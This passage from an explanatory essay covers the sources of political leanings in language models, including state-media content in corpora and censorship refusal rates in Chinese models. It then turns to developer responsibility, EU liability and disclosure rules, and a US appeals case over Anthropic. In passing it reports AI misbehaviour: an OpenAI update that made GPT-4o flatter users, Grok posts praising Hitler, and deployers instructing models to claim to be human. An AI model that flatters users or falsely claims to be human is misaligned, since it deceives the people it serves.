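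The title of the study overstates the role of "the humans". Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that OLMo 3's stances on domestic policy kept the same direction across its training stages and differed only in strength. Post-training may therefore amplify a leaning from the corpus as well as create a new one. Even a change that clearly occurs in post-training may be unintended, for example if a company trains its model on answers written by another model.

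*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, provides direct evidence that the corpus matters. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in the open corpus CulturaX, 1.64% of the Chinese text, closely matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. That was about 41 times the share matching Chinese Wikipedia. They then continued pretraining a Llama 2 model on such media, and after 6,400 documents its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. A developer who collected Chinese web pages without any political aim could therefore pass on a government's choices. Across 37 countries, commercial models were also more favourable to governments of countries with little media freedom when asked in the local language, although this result is only a correlation.

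Government rules can also affect developers' deliberate choices. China's 2023 regulations require companies to keep generative AI in line with "core socialist values" and to prevent prohibited content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. For questions asked in Chinese, the refusal rate was about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. It was at most 2.8% for the five models from outside China.

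Several results help to separate the effect of company policy from that of training language. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general lack of ability wouldn't explain. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the regulations took effect. Pan and Xu's study probably provides the best evidence for deliberate choices among these studies, though they stress that they observed finished models and did not prove that the regulations caused the refusals. Documents missing from a censored corpus could still account for some of the inaccurate answers they found.

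A company's nationality doesn't reliably predict its model's views on foreign policy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the text of 5,555 United Nations resolutions and asked whether they would support, oppose or abstain on each. GPT-5 supported 97% and DeepSeek 38%. On 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed but China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, GPT-5 voted yes 96% of the time and DeepSeek 36%. Chupilkin also made an estimate that gave more weight to votes that reveal more about geopolitical preferences. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, it placed DeepSeek closest to France and all four models furthest from the United States.

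The wording of the resolutions may explain part of this. One that the United States opposed calls hunger "an outrage and a violation of human dignity", and a model that judges the wording may agree with it without considering a government's objections to the trade provisions. The sample also contains only resolutions that passed. But the four models were given the same texts and instructions, so the gap between 97% and 38% must come from differences in how the companies built and ran them. Developers strongly influence their models, though not necessarily in line with their government's policy.

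### Who answers for what nobody programmed

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. People are normally held responsible for what they can foresee and control. If a machine learns a behaviour from data, its maker may have been unable to foresee or control it, so blaming the maker seems unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. Applied to language models, the argument is that nobody at xAI wrote the posts praising Hitler and nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule requiring flattery.

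The usual reply is that a developer should be judged on the decisions it makes about the corpus, the rewards, the tests and when to release the model, since it doesn't choose each answer. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can decline to release a behaviour that nobody programmed. By this standard, xAI was responsible for deploying insufficiently tested instructions, whatever it expected Grok to write. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is similar, because the company's rules already opposed flattery but it had no test for it before the launch.

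A model can acquire more behaviours than anyone can test, and almost any failure looks testable once it has happened. It would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for not testing for goblins before anyone had noticed them. Responsibility is easier to establish when the harm was foreseeable, when users had complained or when a company left a known fault in place. It can also be shared with others whose own decisions contributed, such as a deployer that tells a model to claim to be human or a government that floods the web with propaganda.

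Liability law can avoid part of the argument by not requiring proof of fault. Under the European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and its maker can be liable for harm caused by a defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not normally cover a slanted description of a culture, even if the description's origin were clear.

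Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers who place a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, whether the developer used licensed, user or synthetic data, and the web domains from which it scraped the most text, normally the top 10% by amount. An outsider could learn from such a list, for example, that a Japanese shopping site supplied a lot of text.

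However, the summary would not identify individual pages, or show which ones remained after filtering and how often they were used in training. A small museum's website might be missing from the list even if most of the model's information about one garment came from it. The template also doesn't require details of rewards, so the summary would not have revealed why ChatGPT wrote about goblins. Wührl and colleagues consider dataset disclosure a prerequisite for attributing particular outputs, and the EU summary only partly meets it.

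In a US court case, a developer's control over its models counted against it, whereas arguments about responsibility tend to stress how little control developers have. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another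 law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The appeals case concerned military procurement, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a model's answers. The government's argument requires only the first of the five abilities, which is the ability to change a model's behaviour. A customer may worry about a developer that can do this even if the developer can't predict, confine or verify the result.
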